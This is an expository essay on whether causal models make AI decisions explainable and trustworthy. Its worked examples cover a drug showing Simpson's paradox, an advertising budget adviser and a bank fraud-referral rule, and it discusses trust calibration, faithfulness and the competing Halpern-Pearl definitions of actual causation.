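# Whether causal models make AI decisions trustworthy and interpretable to human collaborators

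## What do causal model, explanation and trust mean?

A causal model is a mathematical description of how the parts of a system cause changes in one another. The geneticist Sewall Wright combined equations with arrow diagrams to build such models in the 1920s, and economists, epidemiologists and computer scientists have since developed his approach into a general method for working out what would happen if someone changed part of a system. Most machine learning programs instead find patterns in past records and extend them to new cases. Some AI researchers want to build decision-making systems around causal models, partly to improve the decisions and partly so that people who work with the systems can understand and trust them.

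*Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* (Cox, 2021) suggests that systems that give their reasons in clear cause-and-effect terms are likely to be more trusted than systems that cannot, and "perhaps" more trustworthy. The "perhaps" is important because everyday words like "explain" and "trust" blur four separate questions: whether the AI decides well, whether its account of a decision matches how it reached that decision, whether people understand the account or only find it appealing, and whether their trust follows the AI's competence. Success on one of these does not guarantee success on another.

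### Variables, equations, interventions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the machinery with a gas grill. Four things come from outside the model: whether the gas is connected (1 or 0), where the knob stands (0 for off up to 3 for high), whether somebody presses the igniter, and whether there is meat on the grill. Three equations produce the rest:

- gas level = gas connected × gas knob
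- flame = gas level × igniter
- how well the meat cooks = flame × meat on

If someone connects the gas, turns the knob to 3, presses the igniter and puts the meat on, the equations give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and well-done meat.

The outside variables are called exogenous and the inside ones endogenous, and each endogenous variable has exactly one equation. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) and *Unintended Consequences* (2026) both define a causal model this way, as a list of the variables with their possible values and a set of equations for the endogenous ones. A context is a setting of all the exogenous variables. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, the context determines the value of every endogenous variable.

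The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, such as from knob to gas level and from gas level to flame. It contains less information than the equations because an arrow shows that one thing depends on another but not the form of the dependence. A missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow because, as Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics*, it rules out an influence, whereas an arrow only allows for one, possibly a weak one. He also warns against reading the equations as ordinary algebra. If a symptom equals some multiple of a disease plus other factors, we can rearrange the equation to put the disease on the left, but curing the symptom still doesn't cure the disease. The equation describes an assignment, in which the values on the right-hand side determine the value on the left.

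An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. In the model, this means replacing that variable's equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. Suppose somebody uses kerosene and a match to make a low flame in the grill, written do(flame = 1). The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because nobody has touched the knob. A cook who instead sees a low flame in a normally lit grill can infer that the knob is at low. Making the flame low by intervention doesn't support that inference, because the intervention overrides the flame's usual causes.

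A counterfactual applies the same operation to a case that has already happened: had the flame been low, this meat would have been rare.

### A drug that looks harmful

Seeing and doing are easier to confuse in medical records than in the grill example. Imagine a hospital with 1,000 patients, half severe and half mild, where doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. The drug helps both groups, raising the recovery rate from 30% to 50% among severe patients and from 80% to 90% among mild ones.

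| | Given the drug | Recovered | Not given it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

A program that compares treated with untreated patients works from the bottom row, where the drug looks harmful. As a description of the records the row is perfectly correct. Four in five of the treated patients were severe to begin with, against one in five of the untreated:

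- recovery among patients who got the drug: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%
- recovery among patients who did not: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 80% = 70%

What a doctor needs to know is how many patients would recover if everybody got the drug, and how many if nobody did. The causal model for this has three endogenous variables. Severity depends only on outside factors; treatment depends on severity and on outside factors such as a doctor's habits; recovery depends on severity, on treatment and on whatever else about the patient matters. The intervention do(drug = yes) deletes the equation for treatment, and the arrow from severity to treatment goes with it. Severe and mild patients now count in the proportions in which they come to the hospital, half and half:

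- recovery under do(drug = yes): 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%
- recovery under do(drug = no): 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%

So the drug raises recovery by 15 percentage points, although treated patients recover 12 points less often than untreated ones. The calculation follows a general rule from Pearl. The joint probability of all the variables is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes, and intervening on a variable removes its factor from that product. The rule applies only if the graph has no loops and the outside influences on the variables are independent of one another. In this example, no other hidden circumstance, such as poverty, may affect both who gets the drug and who recovers.

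If the makers of an adviser that only predicts turned its comparison into a recommendation, the recommendation would be to stop prescribing the drug. Under current practice, 640 of the 1,000 patients recover. If the doctors followed the recommendation, only 550 would recover, whereas 700 would if everyone received the drug.

Letting the program compare patients of equal severity works in this case only because severity comes before treatment. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) discusses the case where the variable comes after treatment. Suppose the numbers in the table stay the same, but the rows stand for high and low blood pressure measured after treatment, and nothing else affects both treatment and recovery. The drug now raises blood pressure, which is high in 80% of patients who take it and 20% of those who do not, and high blood pressure hinders recovery. Splitting the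 patients by blood pressure would hide the main way the drug does harm, so the bottom row is the right one to read, and it shows that the drug lowers recovery from 70% to 58%. The same thousand records therefore call for opposite decisions, depending on which way the causal arrow runs between treatment and the variable used to split the patients. Somebody has to know that direction from outside the data or find it out by experiment.

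### Where prediction is enough and where it is not

*From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty in cancer care. A forecast of survival based on a patient's characteristics rests on the assumption that doctors will keep treating patients as they have so far. Using the forecast to change treatment breaks that assumption.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work through a hypothetical case. A medical centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer, because of the side effects, and decides to reserve it for those with the longest predicted survival. Its model predicts, correctly, that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the new policy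 withholds treatment from the very people it would have helped. They die sooner still, and the model now separates long survivors from short ones even better than before. Anyone monitoring its accuracy would see a success. The paper proves that, even in a simple setting with a single yes-or-no patient feature, a non-trivial set of prediction models do harm in this way while their measured discrimination holds steady or improves.

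A treatment decision should depend on how much difference the treatment makes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) states that the best policy sets its threshold on the causal effect, not the predicted risk. Suppose the hospital in the example has enough of the drug for only half its patients. Giving it to the mild cases, who have the best outlook, yields 600 recoveries overall. Giving it to the severe cases yields 650 despite their worse outlook, because they gain 20 points from the drug while the mild cases gain 10.

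Plain prediction is still useful. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, reply to colleagues who warned that any non-causal prediction model may be futile or even harmful, and call the warning overstated. They are right that such models are meant to estimate a person's probability of an outcome, and that a variable can help with that without causing the outcome. For example, a hospital manager who wants to know how many of the patients now on the drug will still need beds next month should use 58%, not 70%. Problems arise when someone reads a forecast as the effect of a treatment, a mistake that *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) calls "semantic overreach".

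Questions about one particular patient depend on the model's equations as well as its graph and data. Suppose a severe patient took the drug and recovered, and we want to know whether she would have recovered without it. One model might give each patient a hidden frailty score, spread evenly between 0 and 1, with severe patients recovering on the drug if their score is at most 0.5 and off the drug if it is at most 0.3. Her recovery shows that her score is at most 0.5, so the chance that she would have recovered anyway is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. If recovery with the drug and recovery without it are instead independent, the recovery rates stay the same but the chance drops to 30%. Under other equations with the same rates, the chance is zero, because everyone who recovers on the drug would have stayed ill without it. A randomised trial would establish the 50% and 30% recovery rates but not which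 of these answers is right. An adviser that gives a single figure for the chance that the drug saved her is therefore relying on assumptions in its equations that neither the graph nor the data can confirm.

### A model of the world and a model of the AI

The model of severity, drug and recovery describes the world, and an AI might use it to choose a treatment. A causal model can also describe the AI itself, with variables for the entries in the patient's file, the quantities the program computes from them, and the recommendation. The two kinds of model are easy to confuse because they use the same words. "Severity" is a fact about the patient's body in the first model and a database field in the second. Changing that field from "severe" to "mild" may well change the recommendation, but it does not change the patient's condition.

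A causal model of the adviser that recommends stopping the drug has three steps: the adviser counts recoveries in the two groups, compares the rates and recommends the option with the higher rate. It is therefore true that the adviser advised against the drug because 58% is less than 70%, but that reasoning is useless as guidance on what the drug does. An AI can also fail in the opposite way, by correctly explaining how the drug acts on severely ill patients when its recommendation was actually based on something else, such as the patient's ward. People therefore need to check separately whether an explanation is true of the world and whether it is true of the AI.

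Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the process that actually produced the decision. It is most in doubt when the explanation comes from a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to the AI's behaviour, because the AI does not use the surrogate to make decisions.

### Interpretability and explanation

A system is interpretable if a person can understand it directly. The standard example is a short decision tree, because a doctor can read every branch and see in advance what it will recommend for any patient. An explanation is an account of a decision, usually given afterwards. The National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) similarly describes explainability as backward-looking information about the logic or factors behind a system's action. It distinguishes this from display transparency, a real-time view of what the system is doing, and says transparency will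 probably matter more when there is no time to read explanations.

The early expert system MYCIN reasoned with explicit rules, and its explanations were essentially traces of the rules it had applied. A large neural network has no such rules to trace, so a separate procedure has to explain its behaviour, and that explanation may be wrong.

Specialists use "explain" in several senses. Statisticians use it for the share of variation that a formula accounts for. In a data set that Cox analyses, fathers' heights explain about 7.5% of the variation in their grown children's heights. Cox notes that fathers could still contribute nothing, if tall men tended to marry tall women and only the mother's height mattered. A causal explanation makes a stronger claim, because it names what brought about the decision or event. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to change for the decision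 to be different. For example, the adviser would have endorsed the drug if more than 70% of treated patients had recovered. Several methods can derive either kind of explanation from a causal model, and their results sometimes differ.

Cox also distinguishes explaining an observation from explaining a decision. Explaining why a patient recovered involves causes in the world, while explaining why an AI recommended the drug also involves what the options were, how likely each made the various outcomes, and which outcomes the AI was aiming for. Telling a patient that the drug raises their chance of recovery from 30% to 50% is an incomplete explanation if they mind the side effects more than the illness.

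### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In this report, trust means a person's willingness to depend on an AI when something is at stake. The most influential work on trust in machines, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), predates modern AI. It reviewed research on autopilots, process controllers and similar equipment, and defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See distinguish this attitude from an intention to rely, and would consider willingness closer to an intention. Under both definitions, trust is a state of mind, distinct from the act of relying on the machine.

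Trust and reliance often diverge. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, mention the reverse, where people have little trust in a system but have to rely on it. For hospitals, *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) further separates use of a model from the clinician's decision, and that decision from the treatment the patient receives.

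An AI's trustworthiness is how dependable it actually is for a given task. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. Trust that exceeds the system's capability leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after a navigation fault, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, and Lee and See give the example of paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

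Calibration on average is not enough. If a doctor knows that an adviser is right nine times out of ten and therefore always follows it, her overall opinion of the adviser is accurate, but she accepts every one of its mistakes. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which means varying with the particular function and the particular moment. Research on AI advice now mostly speaks of appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Raees and Papangelis find that researchers still have no agreed way of measuring any of this. Treatment advice is also hard to judge by its outcomes. Half the severe patients on the drug fail to recover, even though the advice to treat them was right, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient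 without the drug.

The hospital example shows how far apart these notions can be. Suppose one adviser is the naive predictor, with an attractive screen and a simple message that treated patients do worse. The doctors can confirm this from their own records, so they trust it. A second adviser takes severity into account and recommends the drug for everybody. Its advice contradicts what the doctors believe they have seen, so they distrust it and carry on as before. Trusting the first adviser leads to 90 fewer recoveries per thousand patients than having no adviser, while distrusting the second leads to 60 fewer than following its advice. A survey asking the doctors which adviser they trusted would therefore rank the worse adviser first.

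In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) describe trust and trustworthiness as "entirely disentangled". They argue that people always trust an AI to keep a particular contract, such as being correct or not discriminating by race. An AI is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and trust is warranted only if that capability causes it. In their example, a well-funded project produces both an accurate model and an attractive interface. Users who trust the model because of the interface will mostly be safe, since the same budget paid for both, but their trust is unwarranted. The test is an intervention in the same sense as the grill and the drug. Researchers measure people's trust, make the model worse without changing anything else, and measure trust again. If trust stays the same, the model's trustworthiness did not cause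 it.

By this standard, people can trust a good adviser for a bad reason. If the doctors came to trust the second adviser because the screen showed a famous hospital's name, they would prescribe correctly and 700 patients would recover, but only until someone installed a worse version under the same name. A good record can mislead in a similar way. Jacovi and colleagues accept past performance as a proper ground for trust if the evaluation tests the contract in question. The radiotherapy model would pass a test of its forecasts, but the doctors were relying on it to choose treatments, and nobody had tested it for that contract.

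## Why might causal models make AI explainable and trusted?

A doctor or manager who works with an AI can rarely inspect its competence directly, so her trust may rest on an attractive screen or a famous name. Advocates of causal models think explanations can give it a better basis. If she can see why the AI recommends an action, she can judge whether the reasons are good and depend on it accordingly. Different authors defend different parts of this argument. In full, it has six premises:

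1. The AI decides by means of a causal model, or a causal model can describe how it decides.
2. That model yields true explanations of the AI's decisions.
3. People grasp these explanations because they too think in terms of cause and effect.
4. People who grasp them can foresee what the AI will do and where it will go wrong.
5. They therefore trust the AI where it deserves trust, and only there.
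6. The AI can model people in the same way, and so can judge when to depend on them.

### An adviser with a budget to split

One of Cox's examples is a company that divides its advertising budget between channels. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the premises connect. The company spends T thousand dollars on television and W thousand on web advertising, and the adviser's causal model gives the resulting sales as

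sales = 4√T + 3√W

With 25 thousand dollars to spend, the best split is 16 thousand for television and 9 thousand for the web, which produces 4 × 4 + 3 × 3 = 25 sales. Reversing the two amounts would produce 24, and spending everything on television would produce only 20. The adviser needs comparisons like these to find the best split, and they are also the reason for choosing it.

Cox argues that explaining a recommendation essentially means comparing the outcomes it would cause with those the alternatives would cause, and that an optimising program already makes this comparison in order to choose. If an AI works this way, its own calculation gives a true explanation of its choice, and nobody needs a second program to guess at its reasons afterwards.

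The explanation may still be wrong about the market, if television is much less effective than the 4 in the equation implies. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) uses "causability" to mean how well an explanation depicts the causal structure of the problem, as distinct from its faithfulness.

Deignan (2021), in *Human–Machine Understanding*, reasons that a machine is deterministic, so a structural causal model can describe its workings whether or not the machine uses one to decide. People can then use that model to answer counterfactual questions, such as what the machine would have done with a different input. This requires less of the AI than Cox's approach and covers far more systems. Any deterministic program computes each value from earlier ones, so a list of its steps is a set of equations. This is also true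 of a neural network with billions of weights, but nobody could learn anything from reading billions of equations. On Deignan's version, the first premise is true almost automatically, and the hard part is finding a model small enough to read that still matches the machine.

### Speaking the language of cause and effect

The assumption that people will understand causal explanations comes mostly from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causal models. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2019) complains that black-box systems cannot give reasons for their recommendations, "thus eroding users' trust". He expects that combining machine learning with causal models will produce systems that communicate with users in "their native language of cause and effect".

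He had put the point more strongly in an interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018). Without our intuition about cause and effect, he argued, people and robots are "never going to communicate meaningfully". In his example, one football-playing robot complains to a teammate, "You should have passed me the ball". To understand the complaint, the teammate has to imagine a pass that did not happen and what would have followed, which causal models provide a way to compute.

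However, people who think causally may not have the same causes in mind as the AI. A marketing manager may attribute good sales to loyal customers, a variable missing from the adviser's equation. She may also understand that television advertising increases sales, but not that the square root in the equation makes each extra dollar less productive than the last. She would then miss the part of the explanation that determines how the budget is split.

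If she does understand the equation, she can predict the adviser's behaviour. With a budget of 100, for instance, she can work out that it will recommend 64 for television and 36 for the web. Deignan thinks trust requires the machine's actions to be "predictable for a given set of inputs".

She can also foresee a mistake. Suppose a television station loses most of its audience, the true figure drops from 4 to 1, and nobody updates the adviser. It will still recommend 16 and 9, which now produces 13 sales, while the best split (2.5 and 22.5) would produce nearly 16. A manager who knows how much the recommendation depends on television will override it this month and follow it again once someone has corrected the figure. Her colleague who knows only that the adviser has a good record has no particular reason to override it. This is the argument's best case, because the explanation has made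 trust vary with competence. But the manager also had to know about the lost audience, which she could not have learned from the adviser's equation.

The last premise is that the adviser also needs a model of the manager. If she keeps overriding its advice, it would help for the adviser to estimate whether she has new information or simply dislikes television. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024), a survey of teams made up of people and autonomous machines, calls for explanation in both directions, with people conveying their motivations and intentions to the machine. Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues also argue for mutual trust between people and AI. Someone could accept the first five premises and reject this one, since the manager's trust in the adviser can be well founded even if the adviser has no model of her.

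### How much does causal structure do?

Causal structure might guarantee deserved trust, be necessary for it, or merely help. These claims need different support, and different evidence would refute them.

| Claim | What has to be true | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It guarantees deserved trust | Premises 1 to 5 hold for every user and every decision | One AI with a causal model that people misjudge |
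| It is necessary for deserved trust | Nothing else leads to deserved trust | One AI that people rightly trust without it |
| It helps | Premises 1 to 5 hold often enough to improve on the alternatives | Fair comparisons in which people do no better with it |

A guarantee is fragile because it requires every premise to hold. If each of the first five had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five held would be only 59%. No author discussed here promises a guarantee, although Pearl comes fairly close when he writes that the obstacles of adaptability, explainability and causal understanding "can be overcome using causal modeling tools".

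His own caveats count against a guarantee. He warns that substantial errors may result if the true causal structure differs from the assumed one and the data fit both equally well. The graph in his example has the same shape as the earlier hospital graph. Both have an arrow between every pair of variables, so they are compatible with any pattern in the data, and the data can neither refute nor corroborate them, however many records the hospital collects.

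Cox accepts a similar limit. He writes that simulating the alternatives can provide convincing evidence for a recommendation, "provided that the causal simulation model is trusted". People given a causal explanation therefore have to decide whether to trust the model instead of the decision itself. That is often an improvement, because experts can debate an arrow on a causal diagram more easily than a neural network's weights.

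The six premises could all be true and still describe only one of several ways to earn trust, so anyone who calls causal models necessary must also claim that nothing else works. Authors in this field often switch between calling causal models necessary and calling them helpful, without saying so. Cox's abstract states that an AI giving trustworthy advice "should be able to explain" why its recommendations make preferred outcomes more likely, which reads as a requirement. His introduction says that explanations in terms people understand "would surely help", and by the end of the paper future systems that offer them "may help". Deignan writes that a person "must understand the capabilities and functions of the machine", but that trust "may be anchored" on counterfactual queries. He seems to treat the causal route as an optional way to reach an understanding that he requires.

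Ganguly and colleagues start by calling causal modelling a "very useful tool" for making AI trustworthy. By the end of their chapter on interpretability, they believe it will be "paramount for building trustworthy models". The evidence in that chapter supports the weaker claim better. They describe many techniques for finding which parts of a model or its input affect a prediction, but acknowledge that the field has no standard procedure for assessing how well the explanations help people understand the output. They cite research in which explanations that conveyed the structure of a problem had a large effect on users' trust, but an explanation can increase trust without making that trust more justified.

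The most common claim is also the weakest, that explanation can increase trust. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), for example, presents explanation as one of "many ways to increase trust and transparency". Experiments with people are needed to test whether causal explanations do help, and how much.

### Necessary for what?

Pearl's claim that causal models are necessary rests on a proof about what a system can work out, not about whom people should trust. He ranks questions on three levels: what tends to occur together, what will happen if we act, and what would have happened if we had acted differently. Records of what occurred together cannot by themselves answer questions on the higher levels. He told Quanta Magazine that this is "a mathematical fact, not opinion". But he says the limits "do not apply to tasks of prediction, diagnosis, and recognition", which make up a good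 deal of what AI does, so a program can be excellent at reading X-rays without a causal model of disease.

Language models led Pearl to revise the claim further. In an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, he described asking ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by two soldiers on a captain's signal would have lived if the first soldier had not fired. After some prompting, ChatGPT answered correctly that the second soldier's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway. Pearl concluded that his restrictions no longer apply when the data are text, because people have already written causal knowledge into it. He still held that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would need prompting from scratch on a new problem with the same structure. He was assessing the models of early 2023, and by 2025 chatbots could identify causes in puzzle cases that philosophers still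 dispute.

When Pearl first made the argument from shared language, a machine that could discuss what would have happened otherwise would almost certainly have contained a causal model. Now a system can give a fluent causal explanation of its advice whether or not it reached the advice that way. People may find the explanation easy to grasp, but that isn't evidence that it describes how the AI reached its advice.

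Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* that trustworthy AI needs causal models. They point out that designers want several things from an AI at once, and that each requires its behaviour to stay the same under some kind of change. Fairness might require a program that predicts disease to give the same answer whatever the patient's sex. But that can make its predictions less accurate, because some risks of disease depend on sex. With a causal graph, designers can block the paths from sex to the prediction that they consider discriminatory and keep those that reflect biology. In general, they cannot distinguish these paths using data alone.

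This is a good argument, but its conclusion is limited. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that "purely statistical methods may suffice" when designers pursue a single goal under limited changes. They also use "trustworthiness" to mean properties of the system, not its users' attitude toward it. A company could use a causal graph to train a fair and accurate network, then deliver the network without the graph. The AI might deserve trust, and its designers would have needed causal knowledge to make it trustworthy, but its users would have no causal explanation of its decisions.

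### Aspirin and lithium

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used medicine to argue against making explanation a condition of trust. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) disagrees with him but repeats two of his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Patients had good reason to take both drugs because the results were well established. In London's view, an AI can earn trust in the same way, through careful testing on the task it will perform. He calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice".

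Medicine also has examples of convincing causal explanations that did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make a recurrence less likely. A patient who asked why she needed the operation would have been given a clear causal explanation. Clinical trials eventually showed that this explanation was wrong.

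London's examples refute the claim that people need to know a mechanism before they can reasonably trust a treatment or a machine, but they don't show that people can manage without causal knowledge. A randomised trial is an intervention in which researchers decide by lot who gets a drug, and from it they learn what the drug causes, even if nobody knows how. A hospital could test an AI in the same way, by randomly assigning wards to work with or without it and comparing recoveries. If the wards with the AI did better, doctors would have sound causal evidence for using it, even if the AI itself contained no causal model. The trial could also provide the comparison of outcomes that Cox considers central to an explanation, but it could not explain how the AI arrives at its advice.

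Hatherley and colleagues reply that patients' health depends on what doctors do with the AI's output, not just on its accuracy, and doctors may ignore a system they cannot understand. Suppose a black box is right 95% of the time, but doctors follow it in only 60% of cases and otherwise rely on their own judgment, which is right 80% of the time. If their choice of when to follow it is unrelated to whether the system or the doctor is right, the decisions are correct 89% of the time. A less accurate but interpretable system, right 92% of the time, would lead to more correct decisions if doctors always followed it.

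London could accept all of this and recommend a trial of doctors and AI together, which would reveal the difference. If doctors behave as the example assumes, the reply shows that interpretability can be worth some loss of accuracy, but not that trust is impossible without it.

### When the track record runs out

A track record covers only the conditions under which it was compiled, which is a harder problem for London. Cox observes that current AI systems are typically "most fragile and least trustworthy in novel situations". Pearl told Mackenzie that a program which learns chess by trial and error can learn which of two moves wins more often, but cannot infer anything from this about a third move it has never tried. It also cannot combine its results for two separate actions to predict the effect of doing both.

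Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's comparison of Babylonian and Greek astronomy. The Babylonians predicted the sky more accurately than the Greeks, without a model of what they were predicting. The Greeks had models that included tubes of fire and an earth riding on turtles. Though poor, these models gave the Greeks something to ask new questions about. Eratosthenes, a Greek, measured the radius of the earth, an experiment that Pearl thinks would never have occurred to a Babylonian.

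The advertising adviser shows the strength and the limit of this reply. Its equation gives an answer for a budget of 100 even if the company has never spent more than 30, which a bare record of past campaigns cannot do. But if the company estimated the equation from campaigns of between 20 and 30, nobody knows whether the equation's square roots still hold at 100. Cox likewise says that a causal model can support recommendations in a new situation "as long as the relevant causal laws are known" and apply there. The change that makes a track record useless may also make the equations false. Causal models therefore extend trust beyond past experience only as far as people have reason to think that the mechanisms stay the same. Unlike a bare record, they let the manager see which assumption she is applying beyond the data. Cox also wants advisers to report how uncertain they are in unfamiliar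 situations.

### Contesting a decision

People affected by an AI's decision also want an explanation so that they can challenge it. If an AI is right 95% of the time and a hospital refuses a patient treatment on its advice, she can't tell from that figure whether her case is one of the mistakes. Kong and colleagues say that the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, stresses people's right to question such decisions. To question this one, the patient needs to know what it depended on. If it depended on the ward she was in, she can object that the ward has nothing to do with whether the treatment would help her.

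Her objection therefore requires both a faithful account of the AI and knowledge of the world. Hatherley and colleagues draw a related distinction between an explanation, which gives the reasons someone reached a judgment, and a justification, which shows that the judgment is a good one. They complain that research on explainable AI has concentrated on explanation and neglected justification. Causal models are attractive because they can in principle provide both.

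Responsibility also depends on counterfactuals. Pearl notes that in a civil court, a defendant is responsible for an injury if it would probably not have happened without the defendant's actions. An essay in The Wall Street Journal similarly argues that machines would need to reason about counterfactuals to discuss credit and blame. Its example is a self-driving car that works out, after an accident, what would have happened if it had not honked at a drunken pedestrian. The car could not work this out from a record of safe driving alone, however long.

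The case that causal models are necessary is therefore strongest when people need an answer to a causal question. Even then, the AI need not answer it. Investigators can reconstruct an accident with their own causal model, and the patient can ask a doctor to examine her again and give reasons for a new decision. She could then contest the refusal without anyone finding out how the AI reached it, but the hospital would have no way of knowing how many other patients the AI had refused because of their ward.

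## How is an explanation drawn from a causal model?

To contest a decision, a person has to know what it depended on. With a correct causal model of the program that made the decision, they should be able to calculate this. But there are several ways to do the calculation, and they can give different answers for the same decision even when the model is complete and true of the AI. Whether the model is complete and true is a separate problem.

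### The but-for test

Suppose a bank's program refers loan applications to the fraud team under a simple rule:

referral = income mismatch or listed postcode

An income mismatch means the income on the form differs from the tax records. A listed postcode is one on the bank's list of high-fraud areas. One applicant has both, so the program refers her application, and she asks why.

Courts often use the but-for test: A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. With a causal model, we can run the test by intervening on A and recomputing B. If we remove only the applicant's income mismatch, or only take her postcode off the list, the program still refers her because the other fact is enough. Neither fact passes the test, so it looks as if neither contributed to the referral.

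If she complains that her neighbours' frauds aren't evidence against her, the bank can truthfully reply that the program would have referred her anyway. It can give the same reply if she complains about the income check.

The test works well if the rule requires both facts. Removing either one would then stop the referral, so each is a cause. The two rules share a causal graph and differ only in the equation.

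### Three definitions of an actual cause

An actual cause is whatever brought about one particular event, such as this referral, as opposed to a general tendency, such as smoking causing cancer. The best-known definitions come from Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, who published one in 2001 and an updated one in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then proposed a third. In all three, a set of one or more facts is an actual cause of an event if it meets these conditions:

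1. The facts and the event both occurred.
2. Changing the facts would have prevented the event, perhaps with some other variables set to chosen values.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Without the last condition, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping a cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause of it.

The definitions differ over how we may set the other variables. The 2001 definition allows values they did not actually have, as long as the event would still occur with the supposed cause unchanged. We may therefore suppose that the applicant's postcode is not on the list. The program then refers her if there is a mismatch and not otherwise, so the mismatch is a cause. The postcode is also a cause by the same reasoning. The 2005 update adds further safeguards but leads to the same result here.

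Under Halpern's modified definition, we can freeze other variables only at the values they actually had. Her postcode was on the list, and if we freeze it there, removing the mismatch does not stop the referral. The referral stops only if we change both facts. The cause is therefore the mismatch and the postcode together, and each is only part of a cause. Halpern considers it an advantage that the definition distinguishes a rule where either fact is enough from one that requires both.

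The earlier definitions can produce strange causes because they allow variables to be set to values they did not actually take. In one of Halpern's examples, candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, and only the votes for A are causes of the victory. But if there is a third candidate, C, who gets no votes, the earlier definitions also count the votes for B as causes of A's victory. If eight of A's voters had switched to C, A would have led C by 9 votes to 8, and a B voter who also switched to C would have produced a tie. The modified definition rules this out because A's eight voters did not actually switch.

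*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes the modified definition as the simplest to state and the easiest to work with. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses it to find the causes of neural networks' predictions, and *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies the theory of actual causes to the failures of a self-driving car system. But researchers haven't settled on one definition. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's original account, and compares twelve definitions. Halpern writes that he knows "no way to argue convincingly" that any definition is the right one, and hopes only to show that his is useful.

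Under all three definitions, a fact is a cause if it passes the but-for test on its own. The definitions give different results when an event has backup causes, which may be common in AI. A program that adds up many pieces of evidence will often have more than it needs to reach its threshold, and then no single piece passes the test.

### The choice of variables

Suppose the bank's program works in sequence. It checks the income figures first and looks up the postcode only if they match. It refers exactly the same applications as before, but a model of it now needs variables for the two checks:

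- income alarm = income mismatch
- postcode alarm = listed postcode and no income alarm
- referral = income alarm or postcode alarm

For our applicant, the income alarm went off and the postcode alarm did not. If we freeze the postcode alarm at "off" and remove the mismatch, the program does not refer her, so the mismatch alone is a cause. Taking her postcode off the list makes no difference, whatever we freeze. All three definitions agree on this. The case has the same structure as a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's rock would have smashed it a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, but we still want to say she broke the bottle.

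The applicant therefore has a weak complaint about her postcode if the program considers the two facts in sequence, and a stronger one if it considers both at once. No one could tell from the decisions alone which program made them.

A modeller can also change which facts count as causes without changing the program. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. In the bank's case, the modeller would add three variables to the original rule to record what led to the referral: mismatch only, postcode only, or both. If we hold the first two at "no" and remove the mismatch, "both" also becomes "no" and there is no referral. Under the modified definition, each fact is now a cause on its own.

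| Model of the program | 2001 and 2005 definitions | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| Either fact is enough | Each fact is a cause | Only the two together |
| Either fact is enough, with a variable for each route | Each fact is a cause | Each fact is a cause |
| Income check comes first | Only the mismatch | Only the mismatch |

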